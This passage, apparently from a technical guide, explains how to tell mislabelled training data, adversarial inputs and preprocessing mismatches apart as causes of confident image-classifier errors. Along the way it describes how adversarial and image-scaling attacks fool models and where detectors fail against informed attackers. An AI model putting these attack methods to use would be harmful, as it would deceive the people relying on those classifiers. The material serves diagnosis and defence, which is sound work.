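Several detectors use the network's activations, the numbers computed in its hidden layers. An altered photograph of a fox may score high for "blank" while its activations differ from those of real blank frames. Chen and colleagues compared their own detector, AdvCheck, with the noise-reduction method and four earlier detectors based on internal features. AdvCheck measures how strongly the score of the chosen class responds to small changes in one layer's activations. The table gives their results for VGG19, an ImageNet model, with false-alarm rates measured on unaltered images.

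| Detector | What it examines | Detection, worst to best attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive noise reduction | Decision after removing noise | 34–94% | 4% |
| LID | Distances to neighbours in feature space | 49–93% | 49% |
| NIC | Activation patterns across all layers | 94–97% | 9% |
| NNIF | Influential and similar training images | 66–92% | 24% |
| ML-LOO | Importance of individual features | 78–93% | 15% |
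| AdvCheck | Response to changes in one layer | 97–99% | 0.4% |

AdvCheck had the best results by far, but its designers ran the tests. They also let some attacks change pixel values by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is easy to see. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that tested eight detectors, reported less favourable results for some of the same methods. Averaged over four attacks that used only the model's outputs, NIC caught 80% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones, while LID caught 68% and wrongly flagged 6%. SFAD had the highest detection rate, 95%, with 11% false alarms. MagNet wrongly flagged only 0.5% of unaltered images but missed three quarters of the adversarial ones.

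Results from a single attack also tend to overstate how well a detector works. *MEAD* (2022) counts a detection as successful only if the detector catches every version of an image that a set of attacks produces. All the detectors in the study did worse by this measure. Bahat and colleagues report that most detectors do far worse still against attackers who know how the detectors work.

The most relevant result for diagnosing errors comes from a smaller test that Chen and colleagues ran without any attacks. They took 500 training images that a CIFAR-10 model had misclassified and 500 more that it misclassified after they simulated bad weather. The earlier detectors flagged about 70% of these images on average, and AdvCheck flagged up to 97%. Chen and colleagues present the higher rate as an advantage, which it is for a system that has to stop every kind of mistake, but an analyst can't use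 a detector that flags almost every mistake to work out which ones were caused by attacks.

### Comparing the image with its original

If the analyst has an earlier copy of the image, the most direct test is to run both copies through the model with identical processing. If the model judges the earlier copy correctly and the later one wrongly, whatever changed between them caused the error. If it misjudges both, the change was not necessary for the error.

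This test has no general detection rate, because its result depends on how trustworthy and how early the original is. Nearly every innocent edit also makes the files differ. Messaging services recompress photographs, editing software converts their colours, and changing only the caption can alter the file without changing any pixels. The analyst should therefore compare the decoded pixels as well as the files.

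To test whether recompression could explain the difference between the files, the analyst can save the original at several quality settings and run the model on each copy. If many of the copies produce the same confident error, an accident is a reasonable explanation. If none does, and the difference doesn't resemble compression, the case for deliberate alteration is stronger. The analyst should run the same test on control images, since recompression may change the model's decisions on some of those too.

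When no original exists, a fresh photograph of the same object can help show whether the file was altered. The new photograph won't contain any faint alterations made to the old file, so an error they caused should disappear. But an ordinary error might disappear too, because the angle, light and background will also differ. An error that persists doesn't rule out an adversarial patch, since a sticker on the object will appear in both photographs. Some subjects can't be photographed again, such as a fox that walked past a camera trap last winter.

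### Fragile decisions without an attacker

Another tempting argument is that an image must be suspicious if a very small change would correct the model's decision. Bennette and colleagues used this kind of fragility to search for ordinary errors. Their adversarial distance compares the change an image needs with the change that images of similar confidence usually need:

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}(x, x_{\text{adv}}) - F(\hat{p}_x)$$

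Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a slightly changed copy that gets a different decision, MAE is the average absolute change per pixel, and $F(\hat{p}_x)$ is the average change expected at the model's confidence $\hat{p}_x$. A negative value means the decision is more fragile than expected at that confidence.

The search was tested on three sets of images, each with a deliberately created cause of error. One model was trained to tell cats from dogs without any images of black cats, another was trained on faces in colour but tested on them in greyscale, and a third was trained for too long on pictures of footwear. After each model was calibrated with temperature scaling, its decisions were compared with the known labels, starting with the images that had the shortest adversarial distances.

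In the cats and dogs set, the first 20 images the search selected contained about four times as many errors as the scores implied, while a random sample contained about as many as expected. After 50 images the ratio was still above two. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur, or on a light background, that the model classified as cats. The search also had the highest standardised discovery ratio on the other two sets.

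These decisions were fragile because of what the models had learned or how the images differed from the training data, and no attacker was involved. A short adversarial distance is therefore useful for finding errors but does not prove an attack. The study counted any score above 0.65 as high confidence, so the ratio could differ at a threshold of 0.99.

*Facial Attributes* (2018) uses the term "natural adversarial images" for unaltered images that a model misclassifies but would classify correctly after an imperceptible change.

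Obvious mistakes may suggest an attack more strongly than understandable ones do, at least when the model's training data has few gaps. Kindermans and Staats provide some support for this, using curves drawn by a program that either cross themselves or do not, which let them measure how close each curve was to belonging to the other class. Of the model's ordinary errors, 53% were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 6% of all curves. Attacks succeeded on nearly any curve, including those whose class was obvious. But their model had trained on 66 million correctly labelled images. A model with gaps in its training data can make obvious mistakes without an attacker, as it did with the light-furred dogs.

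### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Rare attacks cause the same problem for a detector as rare relevant images do for a selection model. The earlier formula for selections also gives the odds that an alarm is right, with attacked images in place of relevant ones.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of the adversarial images but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It flags 950 adversarial images and 49,950 clean ones, so only about 1.9% of the 50,900 flagged images are adversarial.

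| Attacks caught | False alarms | Images attacked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 85.9% | 8.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |

The last row uses feature squeezing's results on ImageNet. The first row is closer to how researchers often test detectors. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports precision, the share of alarms that are correct, on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Precision will be much lower in a system where attacks are rare, even if the detector works just as well.

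When attacks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few attacks. *NeuroTrace* (2026) accordingly includes detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% among its measures. Some new detectors still accept many false alarms to catch more attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports at least 98.8% detection on ImageNet, but says only that false alarms stay below 55% at its largest setting. The false-alarm rate in use may also differ from the one set in advance. *PASA* (2024) warns that a threshold chosen on validation images is very unlikely to give the same rate on new ones. Xu and colleagues set a target of 5%, but the actual rate on ImageNet was 8.3%.

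Attacks may be more common among confident errors than among all images, but false alarms are more common too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 confident errors came from attacks, and a detector flags 95% of those. Suppose it also flags 70% of the ordinary errors, which is about the average rate that Chen and colleagues measured for the earlier detectors. It then flags 95 attacks and 630 ordinary errors, so a flag raises the probability of an attack only from 10% to about 13%.

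In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Only 5 of the 275 errors that the detector does not flag are attacks, which lowers the probability that an error is an attack from 10% to under 2%. This figure holds only if the detector catches 95% of the attacks in use, which an analyst can rarely confirm.

The analyst therefore needs to compare the suspect errors with ordinary errors as well as with correctly judged control images. The ordinary errors need similar scores and predicted classes to the suspect ones, and could come from a validation set that no outsider could have altered. If the detector flags suspect and ordinary errors equally often, its alarms are not evidence of an attack.

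### File history, access, motive and repetition

Because the signs inside the model overlap so much, the best evidence of an attack often comes from outside it, and the file's history is a good place to start. A system can store each original file on arrival along with its hash, a short code computed from its contents. If the hash still matches, the file has almost certainly not changed since it arrived. It could have changed earlier, so the analyst should also ask for the copy on the camera or the sender's device. Missing history is weak evidence of tampering because many services remove it automatically.

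The analyst should then establish who could have altered the image and who would gain from the error. In content moderation, the person who uploads a photograph controls the file and may want a prohibited image to pass. If the model blocks that person's harmless picture, the error hurts the person who had the easiest access to the file. On a wildlife project, perhaps only the ecologists and the platform's staff handle the files, and few of them would have a reason to make the model label a photograph of a fox as blank. A poacher might want to hide an animal or a person, though, so the motive depends on what the photograph shows.

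Some attackers learn from a model's answers by submitting the same image many times with slight variations. Chen and colleagues allowed one such attack up to 5,000 rounds per image. A run of near-identical uploads that stops once the model gives the desired answer can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one, because it would be hard to explain innocently. Operators can find such runs only if they keep the images that the model judged correctly as well as the errors.

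Even failed attacks can sometimes be detected. On ImageNet, feature squeezing flagged 25% of the altered images that did not fool the model, compared with 8.3% of ordinary images. At that rate, it would flag about five of 20 failed attempts from one account. If alarms were independent, 20 ordinary images would produce five or more only about 2% of the time. But on a platform with 10,000 innocent accounts that each uploaded 20 images, about 200 accounts would still reach that number by chance. False alarms also cluster because people often upload similar pictures. An unusual number of alarms is therefore a reason to examine an account's files, but it doesn't prove that the account's owner attacked the model.

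Outside evidence also changes how likely a detector's alarm is to be right. If an investigator estimates from the logs that about one in ten of an account's images is an attack, an alarm from the detector that catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 5% of clean images is right 68% of the time. If only a small research team could reach the files, and perhaps one image in a million is an attack, about one alarm in 53,000 is right.

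## Preprocessing artifacts and how to reproduce them

A model can also make a confident error on an unaltered file if the deployed system converts it into different numbers than the training software would have. The mismatch usually causes no error message because, for example, an array with swapped colour channels has the same shape as a correct one. If the original file survives, this is the easiest of the three explanations to test, since the analyst can process the file both ways and compare the results.

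### Decoding, orientation and colour

Most photographs arrive as JPEG files, which store each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and round off the finer ones. Decoding software adds up the patterns to recover the pixels, and some libraries use a faster, less exact calculation to do this. According to *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019), the machine-learning library TensorFlow used the fast calculation by default on some systems and the accurate one on others, while Pillow, a common Python image library, used the accurate one.

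Different JPEG decoders can produce images that look the same to a person but have different pixel values, which can be detected by comparing hashes of the decoded pixels. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran one model on the same JPEG files on five phones. Two of the phones gave slightly different scores from the other three, and the hashes showed that those two had decoded the files differently. As a result, the model classified 0.64% of the images correctly on some phones and incorrectly on others. This did not happen with PNG files, which store pixels without loss.

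Orientation mistakes are much larger. Phones often save a photograph the way the sensor recorded it and add a tag specifying how to rotate it for display. If the deployed software ignores the tag, the model receives the photograph unrotated, with a standing deer turned on its side. An analyst can easily miss this, because most image viewers apply the tag and display the photograph upright.

Mixing up the colour order is another common error. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of MobileNet, which takes each pixel's values in the order red, green, blue, and VGG, which takes them in the order blue, green, red. Software that mixes up the two turns a red fox blue. Infrared night photographs hardly change, because their three values are nearly equal. A colour swap is therefore worth checking for early if a camera-trap model makes its confident errors mostly on daytime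 pictures.

Video hardware often stores brightness separately from colour. One such format, NV12, keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each block of four pixels. This halves the storage from 24 bits per pixel to 12. Converting the image back to red, green and blue cannot restore the lost colour detail, so the edges between coloured areas change slightly.

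### Cropping and resizing

Many ImageNet models use only the central 87.5% of a photograph's width and height, which leaves out about 23% of its area. If the deployed system skips this crop, objects reach the model 12.5% smaller and the input includes the edges of the scene. *Challenges and Pitfalls* found that this changed a model's predictions, especially when the margins contained something meaningful. In a system like SpeciesNet, a detector's box determines the crop, so a fault before the detector can also move the crop and perhaps cut off the animal's head.

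The next step, resizing, has to choose a value for each pixel of the smaller image. If the new width is a fraction $s$ of the old one, the centre of output column $n$ falls at position

$$G_n = \frac{n}{s} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)$$

in the original, counting columns from 0. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, gives this formula for centred grids. When the width halves, $s$ is 0.5 and the position is $2n + 0.5$, exactly halfway between two original columns.

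Suppose the original has alternating black (0) and white (255) columns and is shrunk to half its width. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies the closest column, but here two are equally close. Software that rounds down picks columns 0, 2, 4 and so on, which produces a solid black image, while software that rounds up produces a solid white one. Averaging each pair of columns gives a uniform grey of 127.5. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) demonstrates the same effect with a 6 by 6 pixel test image that became completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV, another common library, although both used nearest-neighbour sampling. The effect on real photographs is less obvious but can still change a network's prediction.

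In most photographs, the closest things to such stripes are fur, grass and wire fences. To shrink them properly, software must average out detail too fine for the new grid, which is called antialiasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) explains that Pillow does this consistently, except in nearest-neighbour sampling, while TensorFlow 2 makes it optional. Without antialiasing, the common bilinear method combines only the four original pixels nearest to each new position. If it shrinks a photograph eightfold in each direction, it uses at most 4 of every 64 pixels, so a thin whisker may break up or vanish. Attackers can also exploit the unused pixels.

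The number of resizing steps can also affect a model's predictions. A service might make a preview first and then shrink it to the model's input size. Shocher shows that halving an image's size twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step. When common libraries shrank 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels wide, some of a classifier's top predictions depended on whether the resizing took one step or several. The sample is small, and the test measured whether predictions stayed the same, not whether they were right.

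*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), which covers industrial cameras, warns that a hidden resize or a colour mismatch can alter the model's input while the application code stays the same. Unchanged application code is therefore weak evidence that the preprocessing is unchanged.

### Scaling pixel values

Many models take pixel values that software has divided by 255, reduced by a mean $\mu$ and divided by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

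$$x' = \frac{x/255 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A common choice for the red channel is a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229. The table gives the results for red values of zero, mid-range and full strength under correct processing and under each of three mistakes.

| Processing | Value 0 | Value 128 | Value 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −2.12 | 0.07 | 2.25 |
| Division by 255 omitted | −2.12 | 557 | 1,111 |
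| Division by 255 done twice | −2.12 | −2.11 | −2.10 |
| Mean and deviation omitted | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Omitting the division gives the model values hundreds of times larger than any in its training data. Its logits may grow too, and then almost any class can get a score close to 1. Dividing twice makes every photograph almost uniformly black, so the model produces nearly the same output for all of them.

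Milder mistakes are harder to notice. If a model trained on values from −1 to 1 receives values from 0 to 1, black becomes mid-grey and the image looks washed out. Qiu and colleagues point out that recognition still appears to work but is much less accurate. The order of operations can also matter. Software that divides whole numbers before converting them to decimals may round 128/255 down to 0, so only values of 255 stay above zero.

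To compare the damage, Qiu and colleagues introduced one fault at a time into image classifiers running on phones:

| Fault | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Wrong scale for pixel values | up to 20% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Rotation did the most harm even though most of the models had trained on randomly rotated or flipped images.

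### The SysNoise benchmark

*SysNoise* (2023) has the most detailed measurements of the smaller differences. It covers more than 20 image classifiers, each trained on ImageNet with one fixed set of Nvidia image-loading software. The researchers then tested the same models with other decoders, up to 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and a conversion to a video colour format and back. They also changed how the models ran, for example by using 8-bit numbers or a different rounding rule in the pooling layers, which shrink the network's internal grids.

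The table gives the original accuracy of four models and how many percentage points each one lost. The last column combines the preprocessing differences with changes to numerical precision and, where the network allows it, pooling.

| Model | Original accuracy | Decoding | Resizing, average | Resizing, worst | Colour conversion | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 3.95 |
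| MCUNet | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 | 9.97 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 3.59 |

MCUNet, the smallest model and one designed for microcontrollers, could lose 9.31 points from the choice of resizing method alone. Larger models in the same family generally lost less. The two transformers, ViT and Swin, lost more from the colour conversion than ResNet-50 did, so a conversion that is harmless for one model may harm its replacement. ResNet-50 lost 1.24 points from the pooling change alone, so preprocessing does not account for all of the 3.95-point loss.

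Object detectors showed a different pattern. On the usual accuracy measure for detectors, one with a ResNet-50 backbone lost only about 0.02 points from differences in decoding but up to 3.15 from differences in resizing. In a system that runs a detector before its classifier, a resizing difference can therefore reduce the accuracy of both.

Methods for making models more robust helped little. Data augmentation (training on modified images) reduced the loss from decoding but not from resizing. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) increased the loss for most of the differences. Adapting the model to the images it receives in use raised ResNet-50's decoding loss from 0.98 points to 4.81.

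Consistency between training and deployment mattered more than the quality of the resizing. A ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% when tested with the same method and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour sampling, which is cruder. A ResNet-50 trained and tested with the nearest-neighbour sampling scored 76.1%. Training on a random mixture of methods also worked, giving between 75.8% and 76.4% accuracy on all six methods tested. Such training protects only against differences the developers included in the mixture.

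### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, resize images in more varied ways. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) describes three common approaches: resizing every image to one fixed size, roughly preserving its proportions within a limit on the number of pixels, and dividing it into tiles. The models usually keep the preprocessing from their original training because changing it can reduce accuracy. A team that moves such a model to different software should therefore check that the new software resizes images the same way.

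Even a slight resize can change these models' answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shrank 560 test images to 90% of their size, which changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 6% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On a larger version of the same test, shrinking the images changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers but only 2% for three other open models. One of the three, LLaVA-1.5, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which may explain its stability. When the questions were about text in photographs, shrinking the images changed 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers.

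Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer model, had a similar rate. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found that slight scaling changed 7.9% of its answers and rotation changed 12.2%. Among the models tested, larger ones were more accurate but no more stable. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that barely visible differences in JPEG compression could alter the ranking of closely matched models on questions about markers drawn on images.

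All these researchers changed the images on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often deployed systems contain a mismatch, but they suggest what an accidental resize could do. The models are small or, by late 2026, fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How a small drop in accuracy hides many changed decisions

Accuracy figures understate the effect of a mismatch because some wrong decisions become right by chance. Suppose a new resizing method makes 300 of 10,000 decisions newly wrong and 200 newly right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, as if there were only 100 new errors, but 500 decisions have changed:

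$$\text{net loss} = 3\% - 2\% = 1\% \qquad \text{decisions changed} = 3\% + 2\% = 5\%$$

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the newly wrong decisions "negative flips" and the newly right ones "positive flips". An analyst looking for the cause of particular errors needs the number of negative flips, which the change in accuracy doesn't reveal.

A model's accuracy with two different decoders only loosely limits how many of its decisions differ between them. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models cannot disagree on a larger share of images than the sum of their error rates, since at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The same reasoning applies to one model with two decoders. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.39% to 75.41% when the decoder changed, so its error rates were 23.61% and 24.59%, and anywhere from about 1% to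 48% of its decisions could have changed. The upper end is unrealistic for such a small difference, but the accuracy figures alone do not rule it out.

Cidon and colleagues saved the same photographs as JPEG files at three quality settings and got accuracies of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. Yet the model was right at one setting and wrong at another on 7.6% of the photographs. In another test, they used two programs to convert raw camera data into images. Accuracy was 54.75% with one program and 49.96% with the other, and the model was right with only one of them on 14.11% of the photographs. These figures imply that switching from the better program to the worse one turned about 9.5% of the model's answers from right to wrong and 4.7% from wrong to right.

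The changes in a model's answers can almost cancel out. When Wani and colleagues shifted images slightly sideways or vertically, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right, for a net loss of 76 right answers.

### Running a replay test

A replay test starts from the file's original bytes, saved before any software opens and resaves the image. The system should also record the versions of its image libraries and, if possible, the array that the model received. For SpeciesNet, that array is about 2.8 megabytes at four bytes per number, so an operator might keep it only for high-scoring decisions and a random sample of the rest.

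The analyst should first run the stored file through the deployed pipeline and check that the same error recurs with the same score. If it does not, something has changed since the original decision, perhaps because of a library update. Comparing the current system with the training software would then do little to explain the error.

The training software also needs checking. Qiu and colleagues found that app developers often don't have it and must rebuild it from incomplete descriptions, which can repeat the same wrong assumptions. Reproducing the scores that the model's developers recorded for individual images is a better check than reproducing its published accuracy, because a resizing mistake that lowers accuracy by 1% could go unnoticed in the overall figure.

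The analyst can then compare the arrays after every step. Their shapes, number types and smallest and largest values reveal many gross faults. A hash shows whether two arrays are identical. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, hash the shape, number type and other metadata along with the values, so that arrays the model would treat differently don't falsely match. If the hashes differ, the analyst should measure how far apart the values are. Qiu and colleagues divide the root-mean-square difference by the range of the values, so that steps with different scales are comparable. They also test suspected faults directly. For example, if swapping red and blue in the deployed array makes it match the training array, the swap was the only difference up to that point.

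A difference between the arrays may not have caused the error. To test whether it did, the analyst swaps one preprocessing step at a time and records the decision and logit margin. In this invented example, a deployed system confidently labels a photograph of a fox "blank". A negative margin means that another class ranks above "fox".

| Processing | Decision | Margin for "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed version of every step | blank | −5.1 |
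| Deployed, but with the training decoder | blank | −5.0 |
| Deployed, but with the training colour order | fox | 3.9 |
| Deployed, but with the training resize | blank | −4.6 |
| Training version of every step | fox | 4.4 |
| Training, but with the deployed colour order | blank | −4.7 |

The training and deployed systems differ in decoder, resizing and colour order, but only the colour order explains the error. Correcting the colour order in the deployed system removes the error, and using the deployed system's original colour order in the training system reproduces it. The decoder and the resizing each change the margin by at most half a point.

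Swapping in both directions is useful because faults can interact. Suppose the colour channels are in the wrong order and the pixel values are on the wrong scale, and either fault is enough to cause the error. Correcting only one would not change the decision, because the other would remain. Adding each fault separately to the training system would expose both. Faults can also strengthen each other. In *SysNoise*, using 8-bit numbers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 points on its own but by 1.09 points when added to other differences.

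If the arrays match all the way to the model's input but the scores still differ, the device must be running the model itself differently. Qiu and colleagues traced one such fault in an 8-bit version of MobileNet v2 that produced invalid or constant outputs on a phone. The phone's values first differed sharply from the reference at the network's second layer, where the faster code for one kind of convolution had a bug.

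The analyst should replay control images along with the errors. In the example of the new resizing method, restoring the training resize would reverse all 500 changes. It would correct 300 errors but make 200 correct decisions wrong. If the deployed system made 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, the replay would correct 30% of the errors and change 2.2% of the correct decisions.

Besides matching the controls to the errors by margin, the analyst can test the errors with a placebo, such as a one-pixel shift that restores nothing from training, and count how many it corrects. Wani and colleagues used shifts that corrected 618 wrong answers, although none of those errors came from a missing shift. A replay should correct clearly more errors than the placebo before the analyst blames preprocessing.

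### Small differences and large margins

A tiny difference in decoding is an unlikely cause of most confident errors. A score of 0.99 requires a logit margin of at least 4.6 over the next class. If the model would have chosen correctly with the training software, the preprocessing difference must have moved the margin by more than 4.6. Small rounding differences usually can't do this unless they happen to combine as an attacker's changes do.

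The phone experiments broadly support this. Cidon and colleagues found that most photographs that received both right and wrong decisions had low scores either way, but a noticeable group had a very high score on one phone and a low score on another. Each phone took its own photograph of the same screen, so the differences included the cameras as well as the software.

Vision-language models provide a clearer exception. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved a picture of butterflies two pixels to the left, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer changed from "yes" to "no". Other small shifts also produced large swings in the answer probabilities, not just movements around 50%. This one example does not show how often such swings happen, but it means an analyst cannot dismiss a small mismatch without running the replay.

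Gross mismatches, such as swapped colours or a wrong scale, are more plausible causes of confident errors. A mismatch that affected every image would probably lower overall accuracy enough for someone to notice, but one that affects only a few files can stay hidden. Suppose 1% of photographs arrive sideways because one version of an app ignores the orientation tag. Even if accuracy on those photographs falls by 21 to 39 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.2 to 0.4 points. It therefore helps to group the confident errors by file format, camera and software version before replaying them, and to start with any group whose share of the errors is far larger than its share of the images.

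### What a replay test misses

A replay can only cover what happened after the stored file was created. Many systems keep a preview or a recompressed copy and delete the original. If making that copy introduced the fault, running the copy through the training steps will not remove it. Recompression alone can also change decisions, as the tests with three JPEG qualities showed.

A stored copy of the model's input can partly make up for a missing original. The analyst can rotate the array, reorder its colour channels or correct its scale, as long as earlier steps did not round or clip the values. Cropping and most resizing discard information, so the analyst needs the original to test them properly.

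The replay also can't detect changes inside the camera. A phone or industrial camera adjusts colours, removes noise and compresses the picture before saving it. If new camera software changes those steps, the deployed and training systems will still process the saved file identically. Raw sensor data would help, but Cidon and colleagues could get it from only two of their five phones. Converting it in the same way for both phones reduced the share of inconsistent photographs by only 11.5% on average, possibly because phones process even their raw files to some extent.

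The test also misses a fault that the training software shares. This is often fairly harmless, as with the network trained and tested on crude resizing, but it is more serious if the shared processing removes detail that the decision depends on. When software averages two neighbouring pixels, values of 100 and 100 give the same result as values of 90 and 110. Cakiroglu and colleagues used such cancellation to construct pairs of images that had opposite correct answers but reached a vision-language model as identical arrays. Their method worked for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined. No model could answer correctly for both images in a pair, and a replay would show a perfect match.

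These pairs were built deliberately, so they do not show how often ordinary photographs lose a decisive detail. An analyst who suspects such a loss can crop the photograph to the relevant part and show it to the model at a larger size. If the model then recognises a fox in a photograph it had called blank, the original resize may have removed too much detail. But cropping also removes some of the background, so the analyst should repeat the same crop with only the detail left after the original resize and check whether the model still misses the fox.

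Shared processing can cause a different problem if it varies between classes in the training data. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that image models can detect traces of compression and resizing, so models may use these traces as shortcuts.

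## Comparing the explanations when their signs overlap

Retraining, replaying, and comparing a file with its original each test one explanation. Before running these tests, an analyst usually has some indirect signs, such as errors that cluster on one camera or that began on one day. Most of these signs fit more than one explanation, and some errors have two causes at once.

### What each observation can separate

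The table compares the common observations with the three causes. "By chance" means the observation can occur without being related to the error.

| Observation | Wrong training labels | Adversarial input | Preprocessing artifact | Separates the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors share a class | Expected if the mistakes are systematic | Possible if the attacker wants that class | Possible, e.g. where colour matters | No |
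| Errors share a device or software version | By chance | By chance | Expected | Yes, after allowing for place and subject |
| Errors share a source, such as an uploader or site | Possible | Expected | Possible if the source uses one app | No |
| Errors begin on one date | At a model release | When an attacker arrives | At a software update | Only if one thing changed |
| Replay corrects the error | By chance | Possible | Expected | Mostly |
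| A mild image change alters the decision | Possible | Common | Common | No |
| Other models judge the image correctly | Common | Common | Common if they process it differently | Only if they receive the same array |
| Similar training images have wrong labels | Expected | By chance | By chance | Only if they are rarer around the controls |

Even the more useful signs can be misleading. Suppose one brand of camera takes 20% of a project's photographs but accounts for 70% of its confident errors. This suggests a preprocessing artifact, but fog could be responsible if all the cameras of that brand stand in one foggy valley. The analyst should compare these cameras with other brands in the same valley.

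Onset dates have a similar weakness because a new release often changes both the model's weights and the image processing. If the operator has kept the old release, the analyst can rerun the misjudged images through all four combinations of old and new weights and processing. The relevant date is when the model made the decision, which may be years after someone took the photograph.

A second model is more informative if it receives the same preprocessed array as the first. If its output is correct, the array still contains enough information for the right answer, and the error probably comes from what the first model learned or from an alteration aimed at that model. If the second model fails on the array but succeeds on the original file with its own preprocessing, the array is probably the problem. This test works only when both models accept the same image size and pixel scale.

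If replaying the image through a different decoder removes the error, an attack is not ruled out, because the new decoder may have disrupted a faint adversarial pattern. The analyst can check whether the deployed processing also causes errors on comparable images from other sources. If it causes errors only on one uploader's files, an attack remains possible.

A prediction that changes under a mild alteration such as mirroring is poor evidence of an adversarial input, because ordinary errors are often unstable too. This is true even when the model has trained on mirrored images. Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored images and one without, and found that instability was about equally useful for detecting errors in both.

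Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a model's score, do not separate the causes well. Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. They then compared its heat maps for the mislabelled images with those from a model trained on the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method tested. When 54 people used heat maps to judge whether various models were fit for sale, they relied mainly on the models' predictions.

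### An image that changes when the system shrinks it

Some altered images show one picture at full size and another after the system shrinks them. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that looks like a cat to a person but becomes a dog when TensorFlow resizes it. When resizing skips most of the original pixels, the few it uses can contain a different picture without visibly changing the full-size one.

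A model that labels the smaller picture "dog" has labelled its input correctly. Other models given the same smaller picture should agree, including models trained to resist adversarial inputs, so agreement between models is not evidence against this kind of attack.

The error requires both the altered file and the vulnerable resizing method:

| | Resizing that skips pixels | Resizing that averages all pixels |
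|---|---|---|
| Unaltered cat | cat | cat |
| Altered cat | dog | cat |

This error depends on both the adversarial input and the preprocessing artifact, since removing either one removes it. A replay test can therefore be misleading. If training and deployment both use the vulnerable resizing method, the replay reproduces the error, which seems to rule out preprocessing as a cause. If only the deployed system uses it, the replay corrects the error, and the analyst may mistake an attack for an accidental mismatch. Inspecting the array that the model received is quicker and safer, because an ordinary difference in resizing might blur a cat but would not turn it into a dog.

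The best repair is to change the resizing method, because removing one altered file leaves the system vulnerable to others. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that turning on antialiasing eliminated the attack it studied but lowered performance by a couple of percent. However, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later found that most resizing defences fail against attacks that exploit weaknesses in the resizing and the model together.

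Safer resizing also doesn't reveal whether anyone attempted an attack, so the analyst needs a detector to find out. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) tests two main approaches on 585 attacked and 585 unaltered ImageNet photographs. It uses half of each group to set thresholds for about 1% false alarms. The first approach looks for the regular pattern that an alteration leaves in the full-size file. The second compares the file with a changed copy of itself, for example one shrunk and enlarged again.

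When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best pattern detector was 100% accurate and the best shrink-and-enlarge comparison 98.9%. When it changed only a small patch, the best pattern detector was 89.8% accurate, which means it caught about 81% of the attacks, given equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images. The shrink-and-enlarge comparisons did no better than guessing on small patches, although a method that examined each part of the image separately reached 76%. The pattern detectors failed against an attacker who knew how they worked, while the comparison methods held up better, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both.

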